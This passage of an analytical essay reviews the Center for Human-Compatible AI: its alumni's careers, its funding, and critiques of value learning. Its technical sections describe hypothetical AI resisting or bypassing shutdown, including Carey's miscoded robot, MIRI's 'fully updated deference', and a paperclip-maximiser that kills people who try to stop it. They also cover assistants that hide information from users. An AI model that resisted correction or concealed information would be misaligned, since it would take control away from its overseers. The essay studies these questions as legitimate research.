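| Michael Dennis | 2016–2023 | Researcher, Google DeepMind | AI company | Automatic design of training environments |
| Scott Emmons | Completed, no dates given | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | AI company | Alignment, including how RLHF can lead to deception |
| Adam Gleave | 2017–2023 | Founder, FAR AI | Nonprofit | Reward functions; robustness |
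| Rachel Freedman | From 2019 | Doctoral student, Berkeley | University | Learning reward functions from people |
| Micah Carroll | From 2020 | Doctoral student, Berkeley | University | Effects of recommenders on users; human–AI collaboration |
| Cassidy Laidlaw | From 2020 | Doctoral student, Berkeley | University | Scalable methods for assistance games |
| Erik Jenner | From 2022 | Doctoral student, Berkeley | University | Alignment methods for very capable systems |

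For the last four, the listing is weak evidence of where they work now, since several have been enrolled long enough to have finished.

Russell wrote in 2020 that, as far as CHAI knew, Hadfield-Menell's appointment at MIT was the first time a major university had hired a faculty member whose job talk was about misaligned AI and the new model. Hadfield-Menell planned to spend a year as a research scientist at Facebook before going to MIT, and Fisac spent a year at Waymo, the self-driving car company, before going to Princeton. Both arranged these jobs before language models dominated the industry.

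Shah began his doctorate in programming languages, switched to AI safety when he joined CHAI in 2017, and wrote his dissertation on inferring people's preferences from the state of the world. He then joined DeepMind, more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

Two papers show how the group dispersed. Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan wrote the original CIRL paper in 2016, and all four still have university posts, according to CHAI. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, which won a best paper award at a workshop in 2020, had ten authors, including Russell, Abbeel, Dragan and Freedman. Of the others, Shah and Dennis are at Google DeepMind, and Lawrence Chan is at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. CHAI's profiles of Shah, Dennis and Chan mention no current work on assistance games.

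Chan changed subject most completely. In 2019 he was the first author of *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, a paper on assistance games in which people are uncertain about their own preferences. He then worked on adversarial training and on how neural networks work internally at Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, and by January 2023 he was evaluating language models at METR. His new work still concerns the subject of Russell's diagnosis, the safety of capable machines, but it doesn't require an assistance game or inferring human goals from behavior.

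### The wider group of graduates

Eleven people are too few to show a pattern, and the selection favors those who worked on assistance games. CHAI's alumni list names fifteen former doctoral students at the center. Adding Emmons, whom CHAI lists as an affiliate, brings the total to sixteen. That total includes Chan and Daniel Filan, although their profiles still describe them as working toward their degrees.

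| Latest post | Number | People |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that build large language models | 6 | Shah, Dennis and Emmons (Google DeepMind); Olivia Watkins and Sam Toyer (OpenAI); Smitha Milli (Meta) |
| Other companies | 2 | Thanard Kurutach (Cruise); Thomas Krendl Gilbert (Hortus AI) |
| Nonprofits | 5 | Gleave and Vael Gates (FAR AI); Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety); Filan (MATS, which trains AI safety researchers); Chan (METR) |
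| Universities | 3 | Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford); Hadfield-Menell (MIT); Fisac (Princeton) |

Half of the graduates went to companies. All three professors in the table had finished their doctorates by 2020, which might suggest, but does not establish, that academic careers in this area grew scarce after language models became prominent. Gates and Gilbert seem to fit that pattern, since both took university postdoctoral posts in 2021 and later left, Gates for a nonprofit and Gilbert to run a company.

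But the alumni list is incomplete. It omits Andrea Bajcsy, whom Russell named in 2023 as a recent graduate of the center and a professor at Carnegie Mellon. Among former postdoctoral researchers, Mohan became an assistant professor at Oregon State University in 2021, and Erdem Bıyık, who studies how robots learn from human feedback, was due to become one at the University of Southern California in 2023. Universities were still hiring people trained at CHAI, including people who worked on value learning.

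### What the moves can show

A 50% share would be evidence about value learning only if it were unusual, since universities lose AI graduates to industry in every subfield. The natural comparison is with doctoral students in Berkeley's other AI groups over the same years, but CHAI does not provide it. Even a higher share than in those groups would be ambiguous, because companies may have wanted the graduates for their ideas or just for their skill in machine learning.

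People also moved between CHAI and the companies before the rise of language models. Abbeel was a research scientist at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017, just as the center was starting. Some researchers also brought relevant experience to CHAI. Khanh Nguyen, a research fellow who came from Princeton, had previously used reinforcement learning from human ratings to train systems that generate text, essentially the technique that companies later applied to language models.

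The profiles give a rough idea of what graduates work on after they leave. CHAI describes Toyer, who is on OpenAI's model safety team, as interested in agents that infer their owners' preferences and act on them, which is close to the center's original program. Milli's work at Meta includes designing objectives for systems that influence people and learn from their reactions, so that the results are better for society. This work responds to Russell's diagnosis, but designers still supply the objective. Dennis's work on generating training environments automatically continues research he began at CHAI. That research draws little on assistance games, so his move to DeepMind is weak evidence about whether they failed.

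Two of the graduates who went to universities, Sadigh and Fisac, appear to have kept up much of their work on CHAI's research goals after leaving. By Russell's count in 2020, 33 of the 44 papers Sadigh had written since July 2016 (75%) were on topics directly related to those goals, as were 12 of Fisac's 21 (57%). These estimates are generous, because Russell chose which papers counted while making the case for the center's influence, and the period includes time that both researchers spent as students at Berkeley.

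Sadigh's papers included studies of how to combine demonstrations with stated preferences when learning a reward function, and how to predict people whose risk-taking departs from a simple model of rational choice. The second topic addresses a weakness of inverse reinforcement learning, its dependence on the human model. Graduates can develop a method like this without mentioning the off-switch game or using the term "assistance game", so a search for those phrases would miss part of CHAI's legacy.

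Of twenty current CHAI graduate students' profiles, three mention assistance games by name: those of Laidlaw, Arnaud Fickinger and Mark Bedaywi. Bedaywi started in fall 2024, almost two years after ChatGPT appeared, and lists both inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games among his interests. CHAI was therefore still recruiting at least one student into its original subject when dropping it would have been easier. Hardly any of the profiles mention language models, but this understates the amount of such work. Freedman's profile doesn't mention them either, although she supervised the project on sycophancy.

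No researcher in these records says they left assistance games because the theory was wrong. This is weak evidence that none did, because people rarely explain such decisions in a staff profile. Whether graduates changed practice inside the companies is a separate question that depends on what the companies then did.

### Grants and donors

Private gifts have been CHAI's main support. Open Philanthropy's launch grant of about $5.6 million provided $1.1 million a year, slightly more than half of what Open Philanthropy thought the center might soon spend annually. In November 2019 it recommended another $200,000 over two years for research by graduate students and postdocs, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*. Good Ventures, a foundation, has funded most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends.

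By June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, the center's main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), had committed a total of about $17.1 million, roughly triple its original commitment. The launch grant and the 2019 supplement made up less than $5.8 million of that, so its other support came to more than $11 million.

The larger total is evidence that donors had not given up on CHAI before language models became a mass product. It is weaker evidence that they believed in assistance games, because a donor that wanted to build a field could be pleased with CHAI while doubting that anyone would ever use CIRL. The total also doesn't show how much of the money went to work on value learning rather than the center's other subjects.

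Other donors' decisions were not fully independent of Open Philanthropy's. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, recommends the center in *Center for Human-Compatible AI*. The first reason it gives is that Open Philanthropy, its research partner, considers CHAI one of the highest-impact organizations working on AI alignment, so the recommendation is not a fully separate assessment of the research. It also cites the center's technical papers, its internships and workshops for newcomers, and Russell's efforts to influence policy and public opinion.

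In the 2022 and 2023 progress reports, Russell included funding in the heading of a section on hires, affiliates and workshops but gave no amounts there. He wrote only that CHAI relied on gifts from independent donors who shared an interest in its objective. Dividing the known grants by the headcount would not give a useful figure for spending per researcher, because universities employ the professors and other organizations pay for some of the people who work at the center. For example, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports university researchers, employs Russell's assistant. Students also bring their own fellowships. Alyssa Li Dayan won one from the Hertz Foundation, a private charity, and Karim Abdel Sadek has one for research on cooperative AI.

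Public money played a smaller part, though CHAI had some from the start. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, listed itself and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, as funders at the launch. CHAI held its first government-funded workshop in October 2022, when the US National Science Foundation paid for a meeting in Berkeley on provably safe and beneficial AI. The 51 participants included specialists in AI, programming languages, control theory and safety engineering, along with people from health care, defense and law. Their task was to draw up a research agenda for building and deploying AI systems whose safety people could verify, a goal close to the one CHAI had set itself in 2016.

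Research on assistance games also received some public funding through a student. Laidlaw, the first author of *AssistanceZero*, received a National Defense Science and Engineering Graduate Fellowship, which the US Department of Defense funds. Such fellowships go to students rather than centers, and leave them fairly free to work on subjects that few others are pursuing.

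## The case that value learning was refuted

Critics who think value learning failed on its merits have mostly attacked the claim that uncertainty about goals makes a machine accept correction. Others argue that nobody can work out people's goals from their behavior alone, or that preferences are the wrong thing for a machine to serve. Several of the sharpest results come from CHAI's own researchers. In much of this literature, a "corrigible" machine is one that lets people correct it or switch it off.

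### A human who makes mistakes

The off-switch theorem covers a human who never errs. In the earlier example, an action is worth +10 if it is good, −10 if it is bad, and 0 if the human blocks it. Let p be the robot's probability that the action is good, and let e be the probability that the human misjudges it, whether it is good or bad. A robot that defers gains 10 when the human rightly allows a good action and loses 10 when the human wrongly allows a bad one:

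value of deferring = 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e).

Acting at once is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1). Subtracting this from the value of deferring gives

deferring − acting = 10(1 − p − e).

The robot prefers deferring to acting only while the human's error rate is below 1 − p, the robot's own chance of being wrong. A robot that is 60% sure of its action defers until the human errs 40% of the time, while one that is 99% sure stops deferring once the human errs more than 1% of the time.

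| Robot's confidence (p) | Acting at once | Deferring, e = 0 | Deferring, e = 0.1 | Deferring, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 4.9 |

The confident robot also learns from the human's choice, but not enough to change its decision. Suppose a person who errs 10% of the time presses the switch. For the robot that was 60% sure, the probability that the action is good falls to about 14%, so stopping is better. For the robot that was 99% sure, it falls only to about 92%, so by its own calculation it should go ahead.

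This is sensible behavior if the robot's confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off. The danger is unjustified confidence. If the robot is 99% sure that its actions are good when only 60% of them are, and the human errs 10% of the time, acting at once is actually worth 2 and deferring is worth 5. But the robot estimates 9.8 for acting and 8.9 for deferring, so it would act.

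The same researchers also studied a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the best alternative is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here E[π′] is the average rate at which the human becomes more willing to allow an action as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot therefore does better to defer when it is uncertain and the human is discerning. A designer can't secure deference just by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, because that makes the robot less useful, and more so the more actions it has to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) later treated human irrationality more generally by letting the human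 act on a randomly drawn utility function.

### Errors in the machine's own objective

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines how a programming mistake can lead to misplaced confidence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, supported Carey's work.

In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action, always worth 1, and a risky one, equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 depending on the person's preferences. There is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error in the reward function, which leads the robot to value the risky action at 2 or 54. A robot with the error takes the risky action whatever the person orders and whatever it learns about the person's preferences. The result is therefore −50 one time in twenty, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so people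 lose on average by using a robot with this chance of error, whatever orders they give.

Adding an off switch does not help. The faulty robot is still uncertain about the person's preferences, but the risky action looks better to it either way, so it ignores the switch. Carey then tried several repairs:

- Wiring the robot to obey every shutdown order raises the average to 0.9. The person asks for the safe action, gets 1 from a sound robot, and shuts down a faulty one.
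- If the faulty robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works, it does so, and the gain disappears.
- A large reward for shutting down makes even a sound robot shut down, so it achieves nothing.
- A reward set to make the robot indifferent to shutdown works if avoiding the switch has a small cost, but fails if avoiding it brings a small benefit.

None of this contradicts the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the robot draws the correct conclusions about the person's preferences from the evidence. Carey argues that people most need an off switch when something else has gone wrong, and a guarantee that depends on the designers making no serious mistake is of little use in those cases.

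Checks for such mistakes can fail as well. Suppose a robot obeys orders for a while and takes over only if it has predicted them accurately. If its software treats two different actions as the same, it may predict every order perfectly and then always carry out the worse of the two.

Carey wanted a small shutdown module that engineers could verify separately and that would work despite errors elsewhere in the system. He thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within CIRL. His objection is therefore to relying on uncertainty alone, and it does not refute CIRL.

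### Fully updated deference

A machine can also become confident by learning, which an assistance game rewards. MIRI, whose best-known researcher is Eliezer Yudkowsky, based a more general objection on this point in *Problem of fully updated deference*.

Suppose a machine considers three goals equally likely to be right. Fully achieving the right one is worth 100, and achieving either of the others is worth nothing. If the machine acts on a guess, it can expect about 33. If it accepts shutdown, it can expect the 60 that people would achieve on their own. Accepting shutdown is better than guessing, which is the case for deference. But the machine could also avoid shutdown, observe people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal itself, for nearly 100. Once it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown even while it is still uncertain.

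Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already pointed out the gap. In their game, the robot can learn about the action's value only from the human's decision about the switch. They warned that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide. In the earlier example, if the robot can discover by itself whether the action is good, and investigating reduces its payoff by c, then investigating is worth 10p − c, while deferring is worth 10(p − e). Bypassing the human is therefore better whenever c is less than 10e, which is 1 for a person who errs 10% of the time.

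One possible repair is to have the machine believe that it can't learn people's goals by watching them. MIRI argues that this removes the machine's reason to defer. If human actions give no evidence about which goal is right, they must be about equally good for all the goals the machine still considers possible, and a more capable machine could probably find something that serves all of those goals better.

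A defender of CHAI can reasonably reply that people gain when the machine carries on, if it really has learned their goals and is better at achieving them. The objection therefore needs a further premise, that the machine will settle on the wrong goal. Scott Alexander illustrated such a mistake in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. His imaginary machine is certain that people want a universe full of paperclips in their favorite color, and is unsure only about the color. When people try to switch it off, it asks them what the color is, and when they say red, it kills them and makes red paperclips.

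Alexander published replies from both sides. Russell objected that this machine is completely certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. A machine that did not rule out other goals at the start would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He added that continuing to observe is also an action, which the machine would let people veto unless it was guaranteed to be harmless. He also did not think a small error would be fatal, because a goal that secured 99.9% of what people would get from a perfect one would probably still serve them far better than their unaided efforts.

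Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. He expected that, under any learning rule anyone knows how to state, the average of the goals the machine still considered possible at that point would be far from human values. A correct rule would produce a machine that never needed correcting, but it would not make the machine accept correction, so a mistake in the rule would be permanent.

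Alexander thought the crux was whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of people's goals that nothing people did could correct. Neither side proved its answer. Yudkowsky's statement about every known rule is a judgment, and Russell's figure of 99.9% assumes that the error is small by people's own standards, which is the point in dispute. But MIRI has the better argument on the narrower question of deference. Uncertainty delays when the machine starts behaving as if it had a fixed objective, and whether people are safe after that depends on what it has learned by then. Russell conceded much of this in 2020 when he warned about badly chosen priors.

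### Breaking and repairing the theorem

In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, CHAI doctoral students Freedman and Gleave (2022) tested the off-switch result under more ordinary conditions by relaxing three of its assumptions: that the game lasts one round, that the human is rational, and that asking the human carries no penalty.

With more rounds, a robot that shuts down loses the chance to do something useful later. Suppose the game lasts a hundred rounds and the robot has two possible actions. It proposes one, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly concludes that this action is bad, but the other might be good, and 99 rounds remain. Its best move is to stay on, do nothing this round, and propose the other action next. Freedman and Gleave restored obedience by giving the human a third answer, "wait". A human who wants to hear another proposal can now say so, so a shutdown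 order means that no available action is worth taking.

Longer games also make mistakes more likely, because people find a plan with many steps harder to judge than a single action. Asking about one small action at a time would help, but the questions could then become a burden. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug and rinsing each plate would be safe but nearly useless, so the best policy is sometimes to act without asking.

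A commenter on the post doubted that small actions are always easier to judge, since a person asked to approve individual bits sent over an internet connection would not know what they were approving. The commenter also thought a wrong model of the human was a bigger problem than human irrationality, because a machine can cope with an irrational person if it knows in what ways the person is irrational. Freedman agreed that a wrong human model was a severe problem for CIRL and other ways of learning rewards. She thought such errors were impossible to eliminate in practice, and preferred methods that remain safe when the model is somewhat wrong.

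Freedman and Gleave did not think their results discredited CIRL. Their disobedient robots usually paused or waited for more information, and were unlikely to carry out the action the human had just rejected. Gleave added that, as far as he knew, CIRL's creators had never believed it solved the problem under Carey's assumptions. Many critics were therefore attacking a stronger claim than the papers made. However, the off-switch paper's conclusion calls systems with uncertain goals a promising route to safe AI, so a reader could easily have expected more.

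Researchers outside CHAI have since tried to build in deference without relying on the machine's uncertainty about human preferences. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives a machine five separate objectives and ranks them so that success at the task can't outweigh objectives such as deference, truthfulness and keeping its off switch accessible. He claims guarantees that hold over many steps, even when the machine and the human see only part of the situation. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, works on goals that accept later updates, because a partly learned goal usually gives an AI a reason to resist further training.

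### What behavior leaves open

A machine that infers a person's goals from behavior needs a model of how the person turns goals into actions. It can't determine from behavior alone which model is right, because actions depend on both the goals and that process, and the machine observes only the actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a strong version of this claim in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

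Suppose a woman always chooses coffee over tea. She may like coffee better and choose well. She may like tea better but be so bad at choosing that she always picks what she likes less. Or she may have no preference and take coffee out of habit. All three explanations predict the same choices, so watching her longer can't show which is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a machine can't break such ties the way scientists often do, by preferring the simplest explanation, because absurd explanations can be as simple as sensible ones. "She always chooses what is best for her" and "she always chooses what is worst for her" are both very short, while an accurate account of human psychology and its particular biases would be long. A machine needs some assumption about how people's choices relate to what is good for them, and it can't learn that assumption from their choices alone.

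How a robot responds to its off switch depends on how reliable it believes the human to be. Suppose the robot is 60% sure that an action is good and believes that the human misjudges actions 90% of the time. If the human presses the switch, the robot's confidence rises to about 93%, because it treats the human's disapproval as evidence that the action is good.

Some ambiguity about the reward function remains even when the human model is right. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Joar Skalse, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, Russell, Alessandro Abate and Adam Gleave worked out which reward functions would be indistinguishable even with unlimited data, and when the differences between them matter. They did this for several kinds of data, including demonstrations and comparisons.

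For example, someone may regularly buy a sealed box that is equally likely to contain a red or a blue toy. Valuing red at 10 and blue at 0 leads to the same purchases as valuing both at 5. A machine that buys boxes for this person needs to know which is true only if it can choose the color. The ambiguity is therefore harmless in familiar conditions but can become serious when a machine gains new abilities, which is also when people would most want to rely on what it has learned.

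Asking people what they want helps, but their answers are also behavior, so the machine must still assume something about how answers relate to wants. The best reply is that people ordinarily make such assumptions too. They understand one another's goals well enough to cooperate because they assume that others are not perfectly self-defeating. These results rule out deriving values from behavior without any assumptions about people. CHAI's methods always included such assumptions, and its researchers had studied what happens when the assumptions are wrong.

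### When the machine knows things the person does not

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows, which few people would expect to be true of a very capable AI. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by a CHAI team that included Garber, Subramani, Russell and Scott Emmons, drops this assumption and has each player privately observe part of the situation. It keeps the other assumptions: the human is perfectly rational, the robot has the same payoff as the human, and asking carries no penalty.

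Their main example concerns an assistant that has obtained some code for deleting files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the user knows which. The code is either of a legacy or a modern type, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
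| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user learns nothing about the code from this. Running the code has an average payoff of −1 on version 1.0, so the user blocks it, and +2 on version 2.0, so the user allows it. The overall expected payoff is 1.

The assistant and the user can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Running legacy code gives +3 or −1. When the assistant waits, the user can infer that the code is modern, so the user blocks it on version 1.0, for a payoff of 0, and allows it on version 2.0, for +5. These four outcomes average 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well. The best assistant for a perfectly rational user therefore bypasses the switch half the time.

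Garber and colleagues also proved a more general version of the original result. If the human knows everything the machine knows, the machine can always defer without loss, even if neither knows the full situation. If the machine knows everything the human knows, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the human more information or letting the machine communicate more can make the machine defer less. In a variant with three system versions, showing the user the full version number rather than only its first digit raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the best assistant then asks less often. In another case, letting the assistant send one more message changes it from always waiting to hardly ever waiting.

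In these examples, bypassing the switch is good for the human, since the machine maximizes the human's payoff. Garber and colleagues respond that the payoff in a model may leave out part of what people care about, so behavior that maximizes it can still be worrying. They also leave open how often such cases arise in practice. Even so, the result shows that the off-switch theorem's link between uncertainty and deference does not always hold, since a machine can share people's goals perfectly, know that it lacks information, and still do best by not asking.

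### An assistant that hides information

CHAI researchers found a related problem with the information people receive. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) identify three reasons why an assistant that shares a person's goals might deliberately give that person less information. They count an action as interference if another action would affect the world in the same way but tell the person more.

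Hiding information may be the best way for the assistant to share what it knows. For example, a person might ask a computer which versions of a program are available, when only the assistant knows which ones work with the other software. If the assistant can't send a message but can remove entries from the list, the best it can do is hide the versions that won't work. A person who knows the assistant does this learns more from the shortened list than from the full one.

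The assistant may also be trying to find out what the person wants. Suppose someone has a strong preference between computers built for graphics chips and those built for ordinary processors. Both machines on offer today have ordinary processors, so an honest display would reveal nothing about that preference. By making one of them look like a graphics machine, the assistant can learn about the preference and use it in later decisions.

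Finally, less information can lead an error-prone person to a better choice. Suppose one of two command options is worthless and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A short summary identifies only the better option, while the manual also gives its exact value. Emmons and colleagues use the common model in which people err more often when the options are closer in value. In one version, a person gets about 3.93 on average with the summary and about 3.86 with the manual, because the manual sometimes shows that the difference is small, which makes an error more likely.

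Other results are more reassuring. An assistant with no private information never needs to interfere. If both players can communicate freely, the assistant doesn't need to interfere to convey what it knows or find out what the person wants. In one example, an assistant chooses to turn error logging back on while installing software. The installation fails half the time, and the person must then decide whether to run an experiment worth +1 if it worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, the person should not run the experiment and gets 0, but a log lets them run it only when the installation worked, for an average of 0.5.

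But as Emmons and colleagues acknowledge, free and perfect communication is a strong condition, since messages take time to read and people misunderstand them. In their experiments, a person chose among products whose value depended partly on facts only the assistant knew. Hiding products conveyed some of those facts but also took away some of what the person knew. The more the assistant knew, the stronger its incentive to hide products.

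These findings bear on the framework claim because they show that an ideal solution to an assistance game can include a fake choice or a censored list, which many people would not accept from an assistant even for their own good. Anyone who objects to that has to include honesty in the reward or impose it as a separate rule. The findings don't show that assistance games are the wrong model of helping, since they come from solving such games.

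### Whether preferences are the right target

So far, everyone in the dispute has assumed that a person has preferences that a reward function can represent. Alexander doubted this in his account of the debate. He noted that he had spent the day writing and rewriting his article, and wondered whether that meant he preferred to write and delete articles while frowning and cursing the keyboard.

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton made the case at length in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). Carroll was a CHAI doctoral student, so this criticism too came partly from inside the center. The four argue that preferences leave out much of what values mean to people, including the reasons behind a choice, and that some values can't be measured on a common scale. Someone deciding between careers in medicine and music may find neither better. If the two were exactly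 equal, a slightly higher salary in medicine would settle the matter. Often it doesn't, so giving each career a single number can't represent how that person compares them.

The four also deny that a rational agent must maximize expected utility, and point out that expected utility theory can't distinguish acceptable preferences from cruel or thoughtless ones. They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, such as the role of general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. Similarly, a good doctor follows the norms of medicine rather than simply doing whatever a patient wants most at that moment.

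Defenders of assistance games can answer that θ may encode any goal, including compliance with a standard. This preserves the mathematics, but if people still have to negotiate the standard, nobody knows θ yet, and a machine cannot learn it by watching one user. The criticism therefore applies more to Russell's first principle, that machines should realize human preferences, than to the general idea of a machine that is unsure of its goal.

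### Language models that already understand values

Matthew Barnett raised a different doubt in *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong. He argued that writers at MIRI had expected it to be very hard to specify human values in a form that a machine could use. By 2023 GPT-4 could judge everyday moral situations about as sensibly as most people, and anyone could prompt it to do so. Barnett concluded that this part of the problem was easier than those writers had thought.

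He aimed the argument at MIRI, but it also applies to CHAI. If a network trained to predict text can identify which outcomes people would hate, inferring a reward function from behavior looks like an unnecessarily difficult way to get the same knowledge. A household robot with a language model wouldn't need to watch a family for weeks to learn that they don't want their cat cooked.

Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it act on them. Barnett answered that his claim was about more than understanding. He argued that people could now obtain a usable statement of human values from a model, and could in principle use it to train or check another system.

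Both points can be right. Barnett's argument weakens the idea that machines need IRL to learn what people value, although Russell himself expected in 2016 that they would learn much of it from the written record. The argument does little to weaken the diagnosis, which concerns the objective a machine pursues, not how much it knows. A good answer to a moral question in a test is also weaker evidence than good judgment when a powerful system is searching for actions that score well.

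### Which claims the objections defeat

The case is strongest against the deference claim, which is false as a general statement. Carey's example refutes it for machines with an error in their objective, and Garber and colleagues refute it for machines that share their user's goals perfectly but know different things from the user. More money or larger experiments would not change either result. A conditional claim remains, that a machine defers while it is less reliable than the human and has no easier way to learn what the human knows. That is still useful for an assistant doing everyday work, but it can't serve as the final safeguard.

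The method claim fails only in its purest form, that behavior alone is enough to determine what people want. Behavior combined with a roughly correct model of humans can still reveal a great deal. If Barnett is right, IRL may be unnecessary for much of this knowledge, which is a reason to use another method but does not prove that IRL fails.

None of these objections refutes the framework. Emmons and colleagues found unwelcome behavior in some of its solutions, and *Beyond Preferences* disputes what the reward should represent, but both objections are compatible with a game in which a machine helps people while unsure of its goal. Carey's and MIRI's objections strengthen Russell's diagnosis, because they concern the danger he had warned about from the beginning, a machine that confidently pursues a wrong objective and resists people who try to stop it.

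The dates also count against refutation as an explanation of CHAI's history. Carey published in 2017, as did Armstrong and Mindermann, and MIRI's article on deference describes research as of that year. Value learning was still the largest part of the center's program in 2020, and in 2024 its researchers were still working out the consequences of the theory's assumptions. If these objections had persuaded them to give up value learning, its decline should have begun several years earlier.

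## The case that value learning was absorbed into language-model training

CHAI's program may have succeeded in the form of RLHF. RLHF fits a reward function to people's judgments, so it is value learning in the broad sense, and it has reached far more people than any assistance game. Whether companies also adopted the rest of the program depends on what RLHF leaves out and whether those omissions cause the kind of problems CHAI's researchers predicted.

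### Inferring a reward from comparisons

In the simple form of RLHF that Paul Christiano and colleagues described in 2017, a person looks at two records of what a system did and picks the better one. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, write the usual assumption about these choices as

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(G(A) − G(B)))),

where G is the total reward of a record and β measures how reliably the person chooses. If β is 1 and A is better by 2, the person picks A about 88% of the time. If A and B are equally good, the choice is a coin toss. Developers work backward from the choices to the rewards. With unlimited comparisons from a person who chooses in this way and sees everything that happened, they can recover the total reward of every record except for a constant added to all of them, and the constant makes no difference to which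 policy is best.

RLHF is very close to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Both infer reward from behavior, and the common variant of IRL makes the same assumption about people's mistakes. In RLHF the behavior is a choice between two records, while in IRL it might be making coffee. In 2020, Jeon, Milli and Dragan's *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* proposed a single formalism for many kinds of evidence about reward, including demonstrations, comparisons, pushing a robot away and switching it off.

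CHAI's own researchers have placed RLHF in the same family as assistance games. In 2020 Russell wrote that Jeon and colleagues' formalism and a related one for assistance were both restricted versions of the general assistance game, and that together they covered a great many existing methods for learning rewards and preferences. Lang and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, later wrote that RLHF can be seen as a special case of assistance problems.

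Pretraining strengthens the case. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, which looks back at his paper *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Lawrence Chan recalls a naive plan from the mid-2010s: take a huge record of human behavior such as the internet, use IRL to extract a reward function for human values, and train an AI to maximize it. People knew then that the plan had many problems. One obstacle was that the most impressive systems of the day, such as the Go program AlphaGo, could not predict what people wanted. Chan thinks the plan was close to one people had in 2022, once language models could imitate human writing: ask a model trained on the internet to predict what humans want, then train a model to maximize the predicted reward.

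Chan only partly agrees that language-model training absorbed value learning. By 2022, he writes, the default in AI had become to fit a reward model to human preferences and train a network against it, but this was "a much cruder form than CIRL". No human acted alongside the machine, and the procedure didn't allow for people being unsure of their own preferences. He also thinks assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and that the theory was not very fruitful.

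The case for absorption is good for the method claim. RLHF infers a goal from human behavior using a model of the human, which is what CHAI proposed, although RLHF relies on comparisons that evaluators make on request instead of observations of people going about their lives. The resemblance doesn't show that Christiano's group got the idea from CHAI, and Jeon and colleagues fitted comparisons into their formalism three years after Christiano had published. But RLHF can contain the substance of CHAI's method even if its inventors reached it independently.

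The same reasoning works less well for the framework, which is broad enough to cover nearly every way of learning from people. It was bound to cover RLHF too, so we can infer little from that about how much of an assistance game RLHF contains.

### Learning first and acting later

The paperclip example comes from a restricted kind of assistance game that closely resembles RLHF. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues divided the game into a learning phase, in which the human and the robot take turns, and a deployment phase, in which the robot acts alone on what it has learned. RLHF has similar phases, although developers usually keep a single estimate of the reward and treat it as correct. In the general assistance game, one policy covers both learning what the person wants and acting on it.

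Suppose someone asks an assistant for a website and is equally likely to want a blog or a shop. Some of the work, such as the page layout, is worth 4 either way. The rest is worth 6 if it suits the person's purpose and −6 if it doesn't, and the person loses 1 by answering a question. An assistant that has learned an average reward from earlier users, and can learn nothing more, values the rest of the work at 0, so it expects 4 whether it guesses or stops at the layout. An assistant that solves the full game does the layout, asks which kind of site the person wants, and builds that, for 4 − 1 + 6 = 9. If the person had already ruled out a shop, the assistant would not ask, because the answer would add nothing.

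As in any assistance game, the question follows from the shared reward, so nobody has to program it. Rohin Shah and colleagues examined this contrast in the 2020 CHAI paper *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*. Laidlaw and colleagues build on one of its results, which modifies the earlier reduction to a single-agent problem by fixing the human's behavior in advance.

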